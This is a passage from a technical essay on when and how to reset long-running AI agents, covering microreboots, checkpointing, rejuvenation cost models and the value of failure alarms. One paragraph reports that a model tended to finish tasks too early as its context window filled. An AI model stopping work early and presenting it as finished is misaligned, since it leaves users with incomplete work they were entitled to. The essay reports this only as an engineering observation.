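The researchers counted microreboots as effective for 19 of 26 fault cases, including deadlocks, infinite loops and memory leaks inside the application. In two of the 19, the fault disappeared by itself after one failed request. The seven cases where microreboots were not effective included memory leaks outside the application, random bit changes in the server's memory, and damage to the database.

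Most single components recovered in 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, while the whole server process took 19 seconds. In a test with 500 simulated customers and three faults, process restarts caused an average of 3,917 failed requests per fault, compared with 78 for microreboots.

Part of that difference came from where the session data was stored. One store, FastS, kept it in the server process's memory but separate from the components, so the data survived a microreboot but not a process restart. After a restart, customers lost their sessions, and some of their requests kept failing. A second store, SSM, ran on other machines, so its data survived both. Using SSM raised the average response time from about 16 to 28 milliseconds, which is still too short for a person to notice.

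Microreboots can also replace preventive restarts. Candea and colleagues gave two components memory leaks and wrote a service that responded when free memory fell below 35 percent. The service had no information about which components were leaking, so the first time it microrebooted all of them in turn and recorded how much memory each one released. After that, it started with the components that had released the most. Over 30 minutes, 1,383 requests failed, compared with 11,915 when the researchers restarted the whole process. An agent's operator can similarly clear one part at a time, such as the conversation or the notes, and measure which change restores performance.

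The results on corrupted data are the most relevant to agents. The researchers set some values to null and made others invalid, for example by assigning a user number higher than any in use. They also replaced some values with plausible but wrong ones, for example by swapping two users' identities.

When values in eBid's components and session store were null or invalid, the site recovered fully after a microreboot or without one. When the values were wrong, the site started serving customers again, but in most cases someone had to repair bad database records by hand. This is probably because a null value causes an error as soon as the program uses it, whereas a program with a wrong value keeps running and writes the mistake to permanent storage. Restarting the whole process did no better in these cases, because the bad records were stored outside it.

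Data moved out of a program survives a reboot even if it is corrupt. Candea and colleagues acknowledge that the more state designers move out, the less of it a reboot will clean. They say a store must at least be able to detect corruption in its data. One such store, SSM, used a checksum, a number calculated from an object's contents, and discarded any object whose checksum no longer matched.

A checksum would not catch an agent's false note, though, because it only detects changes made after the agent saved the file.

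### When saving work also saves the fault

Engineers can save all of a program's data in regular checkpoints, rather than choosing what to keep, and restore the latest one after a crash. This generic recovery requires no knowledge of what the program does, but it also restores any errors saved in the checkpoint.

In 2000, researchers at the University of Michigan worked out when this makes recovery impossible. They started from two requirements.

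When a program restarts after a crash, its users should see only what they could have seen in a run without failures. Suppose a program flips a coin, displays "heads" and crashes. If it restarts from a copy of its state made before the flip, it may display "tails", and no correct run displays both. The system therefore has to save the result of every chance event before the program displays anything that depends on it. In real programs, chance events include the order in which messages arrive.

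The second requirement is that the system must not save a state from which the crash is bound to follow. Consider a program that fails in four steps:

1. Two messages arrive in an unlucky order.
2. Because of that order, the program overwrites an address that it will need later.
3. It displays a line of text.
4. It tries to use the address and crashes.

A copy made after step 2 contains the bad address. A copy made between steps 1 and 2 does not, but the program will repeat the same steps and overwrite the address again. The messages can arrive in a different order only if the copy was made before step 1. But to meet the first requirement, the copy must be made between steps 1 and 3, since the text depends on the messages. No copy can meet both requirements, so the program can recover only by losing something the user has already seen.

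To find out how often this happens, the researchers inserted bugs into a text editor and a database and saved each program's state just before every visible output. In about 35 percent of the crashes, the system had saved the state after the bug took effect. Those runs failed to recover even though the researchers switched the bug off during recovery. All the other runs recovered.

This kind of recovery would not work for many bugs, whatever its timing, because they recur on every attempt. Two of the researchers read reports of 139 serious bugs in the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database. They judged that 113 of them (81 percent) would recur whenever the program received the same requests. Another 14 depended on conditions that would probably persist, such as a full disk. Only 12 depended on passing conditions that a retry would probably avoid. Generic recovery could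 therefore work for about 9 percent of the bugs, or between 5 and 14 percent depending on the program.

The researchers combined the two results, taking 15 percent as the upper limit for passing faults and 65 percent as the share of crashes in which the saved copy was still clean:

0.65 × 0.15 ≈ 0.10.

By this estimate, generic recovery would work for at most about 10 percent of application crashes. The estimate is rough because it applies bug counts from one set of programs to crashes in another.

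These counts are very different from Gray's at Tandem, where he found only one repeatable bug among 132 faults. Tandem probably tested its software more thoroughly. The later counts may also understate passing faults, because people tend not to report bugs they can't reproduce. And Tandem's backup processes did not always start from the same state as the failed processes. In field data on Tandem's operating system, this was one reason the backups recovered from as many as 82 percent of software faults, since losing state let them escape some faults.

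The 5 to 14 percent range therefore estimates how often recovery works when it restores all of a program's state, not how often an ordinary restart works. If a program has leaked memory, for example, restoring a full checkpoint brings the leak back, whereas an ordinary restart clears it.

Full checkpoints worked much better when the fault was outside the program. When the researchers crashed the operating system underneath the text editor and the database, the editor failed to recover in only 15 percent of crashes and the database in 3 percent, because the fault had seldom reached the saved state.

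For faults inside the program, they suggest checking the state for errors just before saving it, saving less often, and saving only what the program can't recompute from an earlier, cleaner state. An operator can apply all three to an agent's notes and files.

### An agent with replaceable parts

Anthropic went through a similar redesign with Managed Agents, its hosted service for long-running agents. It first kept the session log, the harness and the agent's working files together in one container, an isolated environment for running software. When a container failed, the session was lost. When one stopped responding, an engineer had to open a command line inside it to find out why. But the containers often held users' data, so in practice the engineers could not debug them.

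Anthropic then separated the three parts so that each can fail without making the others fail. If the sandbox dies, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, and if the model retries the call, the harness can create a new sandbox from a standard recipe. Sessions also start sooner because they no longer wait for a sandbox they may not need. The median wait for the model's first output fell by roughly 60 percent.

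The log corresponds to eBid's database, and the harness corresponds to a stateless component. The sandbox is harder to classify because it contains the agent's work. A new sandbox built from a standard recipe can download the project's code again, but the agent's latest edits are lost if they existed only in the old sandbox.

A full replay of the log can recover an agent from a crash, but it doesn't clear bad state, because it also restores any false conclusion the model has reached. A language model has a better chance of recovering than the program with the overwritten address, because its output can vary between attempts. It might notice the mistake the second time, but it would have to do so with its earlier reasoning for the wrong answer still in its context.

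A harness can fetch selected parts of the service's log instead of replaying all of it, and it can alter events before passing them to the model. Anthropic keeps the complete log because compaction and similar methods involve irreversible choices about what to keep, and it is hard to predict what the model will need later. An operator could use the same interface to start a new session from the events before a mistake and keep the rest for diagnosis.

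Going back to an earlier point in the log does not undo what the agent did afterward. If it edited files or sent an email after that point, the new session will have no record of those actions and might send the email again. A similar gap can occur if the harness crashes after an action but before recording the result. This is Candea and Fox's problem of requests that are unsafe to repeat. An agent's tools need the same kind of label to distinguish actions that are usually harmless to repeat, such as running a test suite, from those that are not, such as paying an invoice.

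What a reset should clear can also depend on the model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so Anthropic added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets were no longer useful. Because the log is separate from the harness, an operator can remove an outdated reset rule without changing how the service stores its records.

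### Hourly resets on a simulated island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) ran agents that lost their conversation history every hour but kept their files. They gave each agent a body on a simulated island and told it to be curious, but set it no task. In the main experiment, 13 agents ran for 30 hours each, using Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.7.

Every hour, the researchers' software started a new session with an empty context window and reset the island to its original condition. It left the agent's workspace unchanged, including one memory file for past events and another for knowledge and techniques. Each new session automatically received the whole knowledge file but only a one-line summary of each event.

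Cloos and colleagues introduced hourly resets because compaction was not enough. Claude Code already summarized long conversations, yet after a few hours the agents became less active and often fell into loops of doing nothing. The researchers found that the resets helped, but they observed this while building the system and report no controlled comparison. In the main experiment, the island also returned to its original condition at each reset, which may have given the agents more to do.

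Five minutes before each reset, a message told the agent to update its memory files. This orderly shutdown has the weakness that Candea and Fox identified, because an agent that crashes halfway through the hour gets no warning. The session writing the final notes may also have deteriorated by then. The standing instructions reduced both risks by telling agents to revise their notes periodically.

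The notes helped the agents with later goals. After the 30 hours, the researchers gave each agent a series of goals, with one hour and a fresh copy of the island for each. They gave the same goals to 13 new agents whose memory files contained only the initial instructions. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the new ones. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers of five blocks, compared with two of the new agents. Both groups used the same model with the same weights, so the advantage must have come from the files, and a reset that deleted the workspace would have removed it.

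Some notes were harmful, though. When the goal was to build the tallest possible tower, the experienced agents did no better overall, and two of them built shorter towers than any new agent. The memory of another weak builder, Agent 7, contained the false belief that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. The researchers deleted every mention of this belief, and over five runs of each version, the edited agent built significantly taller towers than the original. Hourly resets had not removed the belief because it was in a file that the agent read in every new session.

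Deleting true knowledge had the opposite effect. Agent 2 had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produced extra blocks. Without that note, it built an average of two towers instead of six. Agent 1 had learned to throw blocks in the middle of a jump. When the researchers deleted that note, its time to land a block on the highest point rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But it also put more objects there in an hour, apparently because it went back to the slower but more reliable method of placing them by hand. Even an accurate note can lead an agent to choose a worse method for a different task.

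These edits involved only three agents, and the researchers could check every belief against a simulator they had built. Operators seldom have such a reliable source of truth. The agents' instructions told them to separate what they had verified from what they suspected, and to correct a belief as soon as they disproved it. This sometimes worked. One agent had recorded as a fact that it could not place the rock, then succeeded from a greater height. But agents rarely deleted anything, and their memory files grew steadily.

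Beliefs that rule out an approach are especially likely to last, because an agent that thinks a method is useless has no reason to try it again. It would make sense for an operator to have each new session retest a few of these beliefs before relying on them.

### A worked example for a coding agent

Suppose a coding agent has spent an afternoon debugging an online shop that sometimes applies a discount twice. It found one cause, fixed it and committed the fix to the project's version history. It then decided, wrongly, that the remaining errors came from the payment company's software. It wrote this conclusion in its memory file and spent an hour on workarounds. The operator now wants a new session to finish the job.

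The safest choice is to rebuild any item that the new session can get again from a source the old session did not affect. Of the remaining items, the operator should keep those that pass an independent check. Before deleting anything, the operator copies everything, including the log, to a place the new session cannot read, so that a wrong choice can be reversed. The example assumes that any errors are accidental. Notes that an attacker planted would need stricter treatment.

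| State | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| User's request and project rules | Keep word for word | The code does not contain them, and a summary by the old session might include its mistake. |
| Conversation | Discard | It contains the false conclusion and an hour of reasoning based on it. |
| Session log | Keep out of the agent's reach | The operator needs it for diagnosis, but a full replay would restore the conversation. |
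| Committed fix | Keep if the tests still pass | It is finished work, and the tests do not depend on the agent's opinion of it. |
| Uncommitted workarounds | Discard | They follow from the false conclusion. The operator's copy is there if any part proves useful. |
| Note blaming the payment software | Discard | Every later session would read it. |
| Agent's other notes | Keep those that a test or document confirms | They can save hours of work, but a reset will not correct a false one. |
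| Helper scripts | Review or discard | A script can carry a hidden limit into later tasks, as the contacts script did. |
| Installed packages and build files | Rebuild | The project's own files specify what to install. |
| Test database | Rebuild | Experiments may have left altered orders in it. |
| Running test server | Stop and restart | It may still be running the workaround code. |
| Passwords and access keys | Supply again from outside the sandbox | The new session does not need the old copies. |
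| Emails and other outside actions | Keep a list | A reset cannot undo them, and the new session might repeat them. |

What a reset should keep depends partly on what went wrong. If the operator trusts the uncommitted edits and doubts only the conversation, a restart that keeps the edits saves more work. If the sandbox crashed while the agent was making good progress, the operator will want to restore the conversation too.

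The operator should also describe the remaining problem in the handoff as a symptom, such as "returning customers still get the discount twice", and list the tests that reproduce it. If the operator writes that the payment software is probably at fault, the new session will start with the same mistake the reset was supposed to remove.

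## Setting a fixed interval between resets

Once an operator has decided what a reset will clear, the simplest way to schedule it is at a fixed interval, such as every night or every eight hours. Resetting too often wastes time and throws away useful context, while resetting too seldom lets more failures happen. Reliability engineers have worked out how to balance these drawbacks and when scheduled resets are not worth doing.

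### Four states

Huang and colleagues included such a calculation in the paper that introduced software rejuvenation. In their model, a program is always in one of four states:

- Robust: it works and is not yet at risk of failing.
- Failure-probable: it still works, but it can now fail.
- Failed: it is down for repair.
- Rejuvenating: it is down for a planned restart.

The program starts out robust and after a while becomes failure-probable. It then either fails or goes through a planned restart, and in both cases it ends up robust again.

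The model is a Markov chain, so the program's chance of changing state in the next moment depends only on its current state, not on how long it has been there. Let λ be the rate at which a failure-probable program fails, and r the rate at which the operator restarts it. A rate of 0.02 per hour means about a 2 percent chance of the event in the next hour. Rinsaka and Dohi, in *Behavioral Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Software System with Rejuvenation*, defend restarting at random times because the operator of a continuously running system can't always stop it at a planned time.

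To find the long-run cost, we can follow the program from one robust start to the next. On average it is robust for t₀ hours and failure-probable for 1/(λ + r) hours. The cycle ends in a failure with probability λ/(λ + r) and in a planned restart with probability r/(λ + r). Suppose a failure costs c_f and causes d_f hours of downtime, and a restart costs c_r and causes d_r hours. Dividing the average cost of a cycle by its average length, and multiplying top and bottom by λ + r, gives

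cost per hour = (c_f λ + c_r r) / [t₀(λ + r) + 1 + d_f λ + d_r r].

The formula's numerator and denominator are both linear in r, so it has the form (A + Br)/(C + Dr). The slope of such a ratio has the same sign as BC − AD, which doesn't contain r. The cost therefore either keeps rising or keeps falling as r increases, and no intermediate rate gives a lower cost than both extremes. The operator should restart the program as soon as it becomes failure-probable, or never.

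For example, suppose a program is robust for an average of 100 hours and then takes an average of 50 more to fail. A repair takes two hours and a restart takes ten minutes. Without planned restarts, the program is down 1.32 percent of the time. If r equals λ, so that half the cycles end in a planned restart, it is down 0.86 percent of the time. If the operator restarts it as soon as it becomes failure-probable, it is down 0.17 percent of the time. If each restart took more than 80 minutes, immediate restarts would cause more downtime than having no planned restarts.

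To follow this policy, the operator has to know when the program becomes failure-probable. Often the operator can't observe this moment, although Huang and colleagues assumed that it is observable. An agent that has just reached a false conclusion may look the same as it did a minute earlier.

*Analysis of software rejuvenation using Markov regenerative stochastic petri net* (Garg, Telek and colleagues, 1995) instead models restarts at a fixed interval and finds the interval that minimizes downtime. In the example above, an operator who can see only the clock should restart the program every 43 hours, which gives 0.94 percent downtime. A fixed interval helps because the longer the program runs, the more likely it is to have left the robust state. Its hazard rate is zero just after a restart, about 0.17 percent per hour after 10 hours and 0.77 percent after 100. Even so, downtime is more than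 five times as high as it would be if the operator could see the program's state.

### When a finite delay is best

In Huang and colleagues' model, a program that has been failure-probable for a week is no more likely to fail in the next hour than one that has just entered that state. Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, dropped this assumption by using a semi-Markov process, in which the time spent in each state can follow any distribution. In their model, the operator restarts the program a fixed time after it becomes failure-probable.

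They proved that the best delay depends on how the hazard changes while the program is in that state. If the hazard is constant or falling, the operator should again restart at once or never. If it is rising, there is a single best delay, which is zero if the hazard is high enough from the start, infinite if it never gets high enough to justify a restart, and somewhere in between otherwise. The proof assumes that a repair takes longer than a restart and costs more per hour.

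Waiting longer between restarts means fewer restarts for the same amount of work, but it gives the program more time to fail. If the risk of failure starts small and grows as the program runs, waiting helps until the added risk outweighs the benefit of restarting less often.

In one set of Dohi and colleagues' numerical examples, the program was robust for an average of 240 units of time, and a failure cost 20 times as much as a restart. When a failure-probable program took an average of 480 units to fail, the best delay before a restart was about 30 units. When it took 2,640 units, the best delay was 485. The delay grew much faster than the time to failure because each restart also gives the program a new robust period, so restarting early is better if failure usually follows soon after that period ends.

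Dohi and colleagues also considered repairs that don't leave the program clean and so require a restart afterward. Recovering from a failure then takes longer, which shortens the best delay slightly, from 30.2 units to 28.8 in the first of those examples. An agent's operator is in a similar position when they correct a mistake in the conversation but the context is still so cluttered that the session needs a reset.

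### The cost of a given interval

If the robust period and the downtime are short enough to ignore, Dohi and colleagues' cost formula reduces to the age-replacement formula, which engineers use to decide when to replace machine parts. The operator resets the system after T hours, or after a failure if one happens sooner. F(T) is the chance of a failure by time T, and R(T) = 1 − F(T) is the chance that the system is still working. Then

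cost per hour = [c_r R(T) + c_f F(T)] / ∫₀ᵀ R(t) dt.

The numerator is the average cost of a session, which ends in either a reset or a failure. The denominator is the session's average length in hours, calculated by adding up R(t), the chance that the session is still running at time t, from 0 to T.

Suppose a failure costs 10 and a reset costs 1, in any unit. Let the time to failure follow a Weibull distribution, a common model of wear, with shape 2 and scale 20 hours, so that R(t) = exp[−(t/20)²]. The hazard is then t/200 per hour, or 1 percent after 2 hours and 5 percent after 10. With a reset every 6.7 hours, about 10.6 percent of sessions fail first, and the average session lasts 6.46 hours:

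(1 × 0.894 + 10 × 0.106) / 6.46 ≈ 0.30 per hour.

The table compares this with other intervals, and with a system that has a constant hazard and fails once every 20 hours on average.

| Reset interval | Cost per hour, rising hazard | Cost per hour, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 4 hours | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| 6.7 hours | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 10 hours | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 20 hours | 0.45 | 0.53 |
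| No scheduled resets | 0.56 | 0.50 |

With the rising hazard, the best interval is 6.7 hours, which costs a little over half as much as having no schedule. Any interval from 4 to 10 hours costs at most about 13 percent more than the best one. With the constant hazard, the 6.7-hour schedule raises the cost from 0.50 to 0.63 because the resets don't prevent any failures.

Setting the slope of the cost formula to zero gives a simple rule for the best interval:

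(c_f − c_r) × hazard at T = cost per hour.

The left side is the expected extra cost of running for another hour. A failure adds only c_f − c_r because waiting postpones the reset rather than avoiding it. The operator should continue while this extra cost is below the long-run average cost per hour, and reset when the two are equal. At 6.7 hours the hazard is 0.0335 per hour, so the extra cost is 9 × 0.0335 ≈ 0.30 per hour.

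### Using observed failures

The Weibull distribution is convenient for an example, but Dohi and colleagues noted in 2000 that nobody had validated it for software aging. They therefore gave a method for estimating the best interval directly from observed failure times. When we can ignore the robust period and the downtime, the method is to try each observed failure time as the interval and calculate what it would have cost.

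Suppose five test sessions failed after 8, 14, 18, 22 and 28 hours, with the same costs as before. With an 8-hour interval, one session would have failed and four would have ended in a reset, after 40 hours of work in total:

(1 × 10 + 4 × 1) / 40 = 0.35 per hour.

With a 14-hour interval, two sessions would have failed and three would have ended in a reset over 64 hours of work, for a loss of 0.36 per hour. Longer intervals give higher losses, from 0.42 to 0.56 per hour. The loss is lowest at 8 hours, so that is the estimated best interval, but the results for 8 and 14 hours are so close that one more failure could change the estimate.

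In a simulation with a steeply rising hazard, Dohi and colleagues found that the estimated interval fluctuated until they had observed about 50 failures. The estimated cost settled after about 20, which is consistent with the flat region around the best interval in the table.

The method needs complete data, so every session has to run until it fails. An operator who already resets an agent every night never observes the failures that would have happened the next day. To observe them, the operator has to run test sessions past the usual reset, preferably in a copy of the environment where mistakes do no harm.

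### Waiting for a quiet moment

A schedule can also be based on work done instead of hours, which makes sense for systems that age only when they are busy. Trivedi and colleagues examined a related choice between restarting a server exactly on schedule and waiting for a gap in its work. In their model, requests arrive at random and wait in a queue of limited size. The server slows down as it ages and can also crash. A restart discards every request in the queue, and the server loses any that arrive before it is running again.

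One study compared restarting a server after a fixed time with waiting a fixed time and then restarting it as soon as its queue was empty. At its best setting, waiting for an empty queue lost a smaller share of requests for every restart duration tested. With this policy, the interval between restarts varies because a busy server may take a while to clear its queue.

The best interval also depended on the measure used. The interval that maximized availability was much longer than the one that minimized lost requests, and it led to very high losses. A slow server counts as available even while its queue is full and it is rejecting requests. Uptime is an even worse guide to an agent's work, so an agent's operator would do better to choose the interval that yields the most correctly completed tasks per dollar.

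The empty-queue policy is also easy to adapt. The operator can set a limit on tasks or tokens and, once the agent reaches it, reset the agent after the current task finishes. This avoids a handoff mid-task, when the agent has the most unfinished work to explain.

### Long computations

Some jobs have no natural break, such as a simulation that takes days or an agent's migration of a large codebase. *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*, by Garg, Huang and colleagues, models a program that has to finish a fixed amount of work. The program saves checkpoints at equal intervals, and the operator restarts it after every kth checkpoint. A planned restart loses no work because it comes immediately after a save. Without checkpoints, a 20-hour program restarted every 10 hours would never finish.

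The table uses the Weibull example above to show how much each measure contributes. It gives the expected time to finish a program that needs 20 hours of work, ignoring the time needed for saving, restarting and recovering from failures.

| Method | Rising hazard | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No checkpoint | 40.6 hours | 34.4 hours |
| Checkpoint halfway | 25.4 hours | 25.9 hours |
| Checkpoint and restart halfway | 23.7 hours | 25.9 hours |

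Most of the improvement comes from the checkpoint. The restart saves another 1.7 hours when the hazard is rising, so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that, but it saves nothing when the hazard is constant. Garg and colleagues likewise found that rejuvenation lengthened the completion time when the hazard was constant, and that its benefit grew as the hazard rose more steeply. In their calculations, programs with planned restarts failed less often, so they never needed more checkpoints than programs without planned restarts, and sometimes needed fewer.

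The method depends on what the checkpoint contains. Garg and colleagues assumed that aging affects the operating system's resources, such as memory and internal tables, and that the checkpoint saves only the program's own state. Restoring it therefore doesn't bring the aging back, whereas restoring a checkpoint that also included those resources would.

Bobbio, Garg and colleagues point out in *Modeling Software Systems with Rejuvenation, Restoration and Checkpointing through Fluid Stochastic Petri Nets* that a rejuvenation should always force a checkpoint, since the program would otherwise lose its unsaved work, but a checkpoint doesn't rejuvenate the program. An agent's operator can apply the same rule by having the agent commit its code and update its notes before every planned reset and at several points in between. The extra saves limit how much work a crash can destroy, but they don't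 clear the context window.

Bobbio and colleagues also include self-restoration, a less disruptive operation that reduces degradation while the program stays available. Their examples include garbage collection, in which a running program frees memory it no longer needs. Compaction does something similar for an agent but, unlike a correct garbage collector, it can discard information that is still needed.

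### Fixed schedules in practice

Many real schedules come from convenience or rules of thumb instead of a cost formula. Microsoft's web server, IIS, runs websites in worker processes that it recycles, or replaces, at regular intervals. Microsoft's *Periodic Restart Settings for Application Pool Recycling* gives the default interval as 29 hours. Administrators can also have IIS recycle a process after a certain number of requests, but that option is off by default.

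Scott Forsyth explains in *Why is the IIS default app pool recycle set to 1740 minutes?* that a Microsoft employee suggested the 29-hour default during the development of IIS 6 because 29 is the smallest prime number above 24. The employee wanted restarts to happen at most once a day, without a repeating daily pattern. He did not base the interval on measurements of how quickly websites age.

A process that restarts at midnight and every 29 hours after that will restart at 5 a.m. the next day, at 10 a.m. the day after and then at 3 p.m. Microsoft's *Memory Based Recycling in IIS 6.0* warns that the restart will eventually fall during peak hours. Microsoft's *App Pool Recycling Defaults* reports that Forsyth considers 29 hours a good default for an unknown environment but advises administrators who know their environment to change it.

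IIS can use a fairly arbitrary interval because its resets cause little disruption. According to Microsoft's *IIS Application Pool Recycling*, the old process finishes its existing requests before it shuts down, unless it reaches a time limit first. The manual for a business application from BOC Group recommends a daily restart "as a rule of thumb" to prevent memory fragmentation. These restarts are more disruptive because everyone using the application loses their session, which is a good reason to schedule them at night.

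A fixed interval is easiest to justify when engineers know exactly when a fault will appear. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power of their Boeing 787s at least every 120 days. A software counter in the generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, and the aircraft could then lose all its AC power. A signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second overflows after that time:

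2³¹ / (100 × 86,400) ≈ 248.6 days.

With a fault like this, F(T) is zero until the deadline and then jumps to nearly one. Any interval shorter than the deadline prevents the failure, so the only choice is how much margin to leave for late or missed restarts. The FAA's interval was less than half the limit. The same reasoning would have worked for the Patriot's clock error.

Agents seldom have such a deadline. The hourly resets on Cloos and colleagues' simulated island were more like the 29-hour default than the FAA's limit.

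### What an agent's operator does not know

To calculate the best reset interval for an agent, an operator needs the hazard curve, the cost of a reset and the cost of a failure. The operator usually has only rough estimates of each.

Measuring the hazard curve takes dozens of sessions that run until they fail. The age-replacement formula also assumes that a reset makes the system as good as new. A new agent session inherits the last session's memory files and workspace, including their problems, so its hazard may start higher than the last session's did.

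A reset takes longer than the few seconds needed to open a new session, because the agent has to read the handoff and inspect the project again. It may repeat mistakes it had learned to avoid in the old session. Frequent resets would also lose some of the token savings from Froger and colleagues' persistent sessions. All of this counts toward the reset cost, and in the Weibull example, doubling that cost from 1 to 2 lengthens the best interval from 6.7 hours to about 10.

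The cost of a failure is the hardest to estimate. If an agent crashes, the operator can add up the lost work and the repair time. If it sends a customer the wrong price or deletes a record that nobody checks until the end of the year, the cost depends on what happens before someone notices. Suppose nine failures in ten cost 10, and the tenth is an unnoticed wrong action that costs 910. The average is then 100:

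0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 910 = 100.

An operator who has never discovered one of the expensive failures would put the average at 10.

With a failure cost of 100, the best interval in the Weibull example falls from 6.7 hours to 2.0, at a cost of 1.00 per hour. Keeping the old interval would cost 1.78 per hour, and having no schedule would cost 5.64. For intervals well below the 20-hour scale, the best choice is approximately

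T ≈ 20 × √[c_r / (c_f − c_r)].

Because of the square root, making failures ten times as expensive shortens the best interval by a factor of only about 3.3. An operator who can't tell whether failures cost 10 or 100 could choose 4 hours, which would cost 13 percent more than the best interval if the true figure is 10 and 24 percent more if it is 100.

When an agent's failure rate does not change with time since its last reset, a higher failure cost does not justify scheduled resets. For example, if failures occur every 20 hours on average and each costs 100, the cost per hour is 5.00 with no scheduled resets and 5.48 with a reset every two hours.

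That conclusion assumes that somebody notices each failure at once and puts it right. Suppose instead that an agent misreads an instruction and enters invoices under the wrong account until its conversation is cleared. If nobody notices, the session continues until the scheduled reset, and the agent does damage for the rest of that time. When the damage costs d per hour,

cost per hour = [c_r + d ∫₀ᵀ F(t) dt] / T.

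The integral is the average number of hours the agent spends in the faulty state before the reset. With a constant hazard, a mean of 20 hours before the error, a reset cost of 1 and damage of 10 per hour, the best interval is about 2 hours, which gives an average total cost of 0.98 per hour. Resetting daily would raise that average to 4.22. Scheduled resets don't prevent the error, but they limit how long it lasts, so they are worthwhile here even though the agent is no more likely to make the error late in a session than early.

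Resetting at a fixed interval works only if the reset clears the cause of the problem. If a misread instruction is also in a memory file, it will survive the reset, and a shorter interval will only add overhead.

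## Resetting when a warning sign appears

A fixed schedule restarts healthy systems along with failing ones, and a system that goes wrong early keeps running until the next reset. Restarting a program as soon as it becomes likely to fail would avoid both problems, but the operator has to know when that happens. The operator can sometimes tell from a warning sign, such as shrinking free memory or a failed health probe. But an alarm based on these signs can miss a failure or stop a system that would have been fine.

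### IBM's server clusters

IBM put this idea into a commercial product at the end of 2000. *Proactive management of software aging* (Castelli, Harper and colleagues, 2001) describes a program that tracked memory, disk space and similar resources on each server and estimated when they would run out. The operator chose how much warning to get. For three days' warning, the program took the latest day of readings, smoothed out brief spikes, and fitted six kinds of curve, including straight lines and lines with one or two bends. It then extended the best-fitting curve three days ahead. If the curve crossed a limit, the program could alert the operator, restart one service or reboot the whole server.

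The forecasts suited failures that follow a steady decline. In one test under heavy load, a large database's committed memory rose from 45 to 100 percent of the limit in ten hours. The database usually crashed or hung after reaching the limit. The monitoring program also needed restarts, because a Windows function it used to read the measurements leaked memory.

To compare restarts based on predictions with restarts on a fixed schedule, Castelli and colleagues modeled clusters of servers that could take over one another's work. Each server stayed robust for an average of 240 hours, then failed after an average of 720 more. A planned restart took 10 minutes and a repair took 30. If too many servers were down at once, the whole cluster stopped, and restoring it took four hours.

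The prediction-based policy detected 90 percent of the cases in which a server became failure-prone, and restarted the server immediately in those cases. The table shows the remaining downtime as a share of the downtime without planned restarts. The fixed schedule uses the interval that minimizes downtime for each cluster.

| Servers in cluster | Servers that can be down at once | Fixed schedule | Prediction |
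|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 74% | 38% |
| 8 | 1 | 74% | 38% |
| 16 | 1 | 76% | 39% |
| 8 | 2 | 2% | 15% |
| 16 | 2 | 5% | 15% |

Restarting servers when a failure was predicted worked better than a fixed schedule when the cluster could lose only one server. A planned restart took a server offline for ten minutes, and if another server failed during that time, the cluster stopped. The fixed schedule therefore had to space restarts roughly 100 hours or more apart, while prediction avoided most of the unnecessary restarts.

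When the cluster could tolerate losing two servers, restarts carried much less risk, and the best interval between them fell to about one hour, so servers spent very little time in the failure-prone state. Prediction did worse here because the model allowed only one chance to detect each decline, and a server that was missed stayed failure-prone until it crashed.

The parameters were illustrative, and the model left out hardware failures and false alarms. Castelli and colleagues expected a reasonable rate of false alarms to have little effect on downtime. That is plausible when an unnecessary restart takes ten minutes and another server does the work in the meantime. Microreboots also make false alarms tolerable because they cause little disruption. But resetting an AI agent on a false alarm can destroy an hour of good work, so any estimate of an alarm's value has to account for false alarms.

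### What an alarm is worth

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, derive a formula for this value. They consider a clean restart, which returns the task's files to their original condition and gives a new session whatever budget remains. Suppose an agent has a budget of 30 model calls for a task and is still working after 16. The formula uses four probabilities:

- q is the chance that the current attempt would succeed if it continued.
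- p is the restartability, the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed with the 14 calls that remain.
- τ is the alarm's true-positive rate, the chance that it goes off if the current attempt would have failed.
- φ is its false-positive rate, the chance that it goes off if the current attempt would have succeeded.

The alarm changes the result in only two cases. In the first, the current attempt would have failed, the alarm goes off, and the new attempt succeeds. This has probability (1 − q)τp. In the second, the current attempt would have succeeded, the alarm goes off anyway, and the new attempt fails. This has probability qφ(1 − p). Compared with letting every attempt continue, the change in the success rate is therefore

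gain = (1 − q)τp − qφ(1 − p).

Take an alarm that is right 90 percent of the time, with τ = 0.9 and φ = 0.1, and suppose that half of the current attempts would succeed. The formula becomes

gain = 0.45p − 0.05(1 − p) = 0.5p − 0.05.

Resetting when the alarm fires lowers the success rate by 5 points if a fresh attempt can't succeed. If a fresh attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1, resetting has no net effect, and at p = 0.8 it raises the success rate by 35 points. The alarm's accuracy is the same in all three cases.

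The table adds two comparisons that follow from the same formula. One restarts every attempt without an alarm, and the other uses a perfect alarm.

| Restartability p | 90% accurate alarm | Restart every attempt | Perfect alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 points | −50 points | 0 points |
| 0.1 | 0 | −40 | +5 |
| 0.5 | +20 | 0 | +25 |
| 0.8 | +35 | +30 | +40 |

At p = 0.8, most of the gain comes from restarting and very little from the alarm. Reporting only the 35-point improvement would overstate the monitor's contribution. The alarm is most useful at p = 0.5, where a fresh attempt is as likely to succeed as the current one and the operator has no other reason to choose between them.

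Rearranging the formula shows that the alarm helps only when

p > qφ / [(1 − q)τ + qφ].

The right side is the share of alarms that are false, so restarting on an alarm raises the success rate if a fresh attempt is more likely to succeed than the one it replaces. In the example, 10 percent of alarms are false, so p has to exceed 0.1.

A restart is also less likely to succeed as the agent uses up its budget. An alarm may become more accurate late in an attempt, when the signs of failure are obvious, but by then a fresh attempt may not have enough calls left to finish. Stopping the agent at that point can still save money, but it probably won't increase the number of completed tasks.

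### Why no single cutoff suits every task

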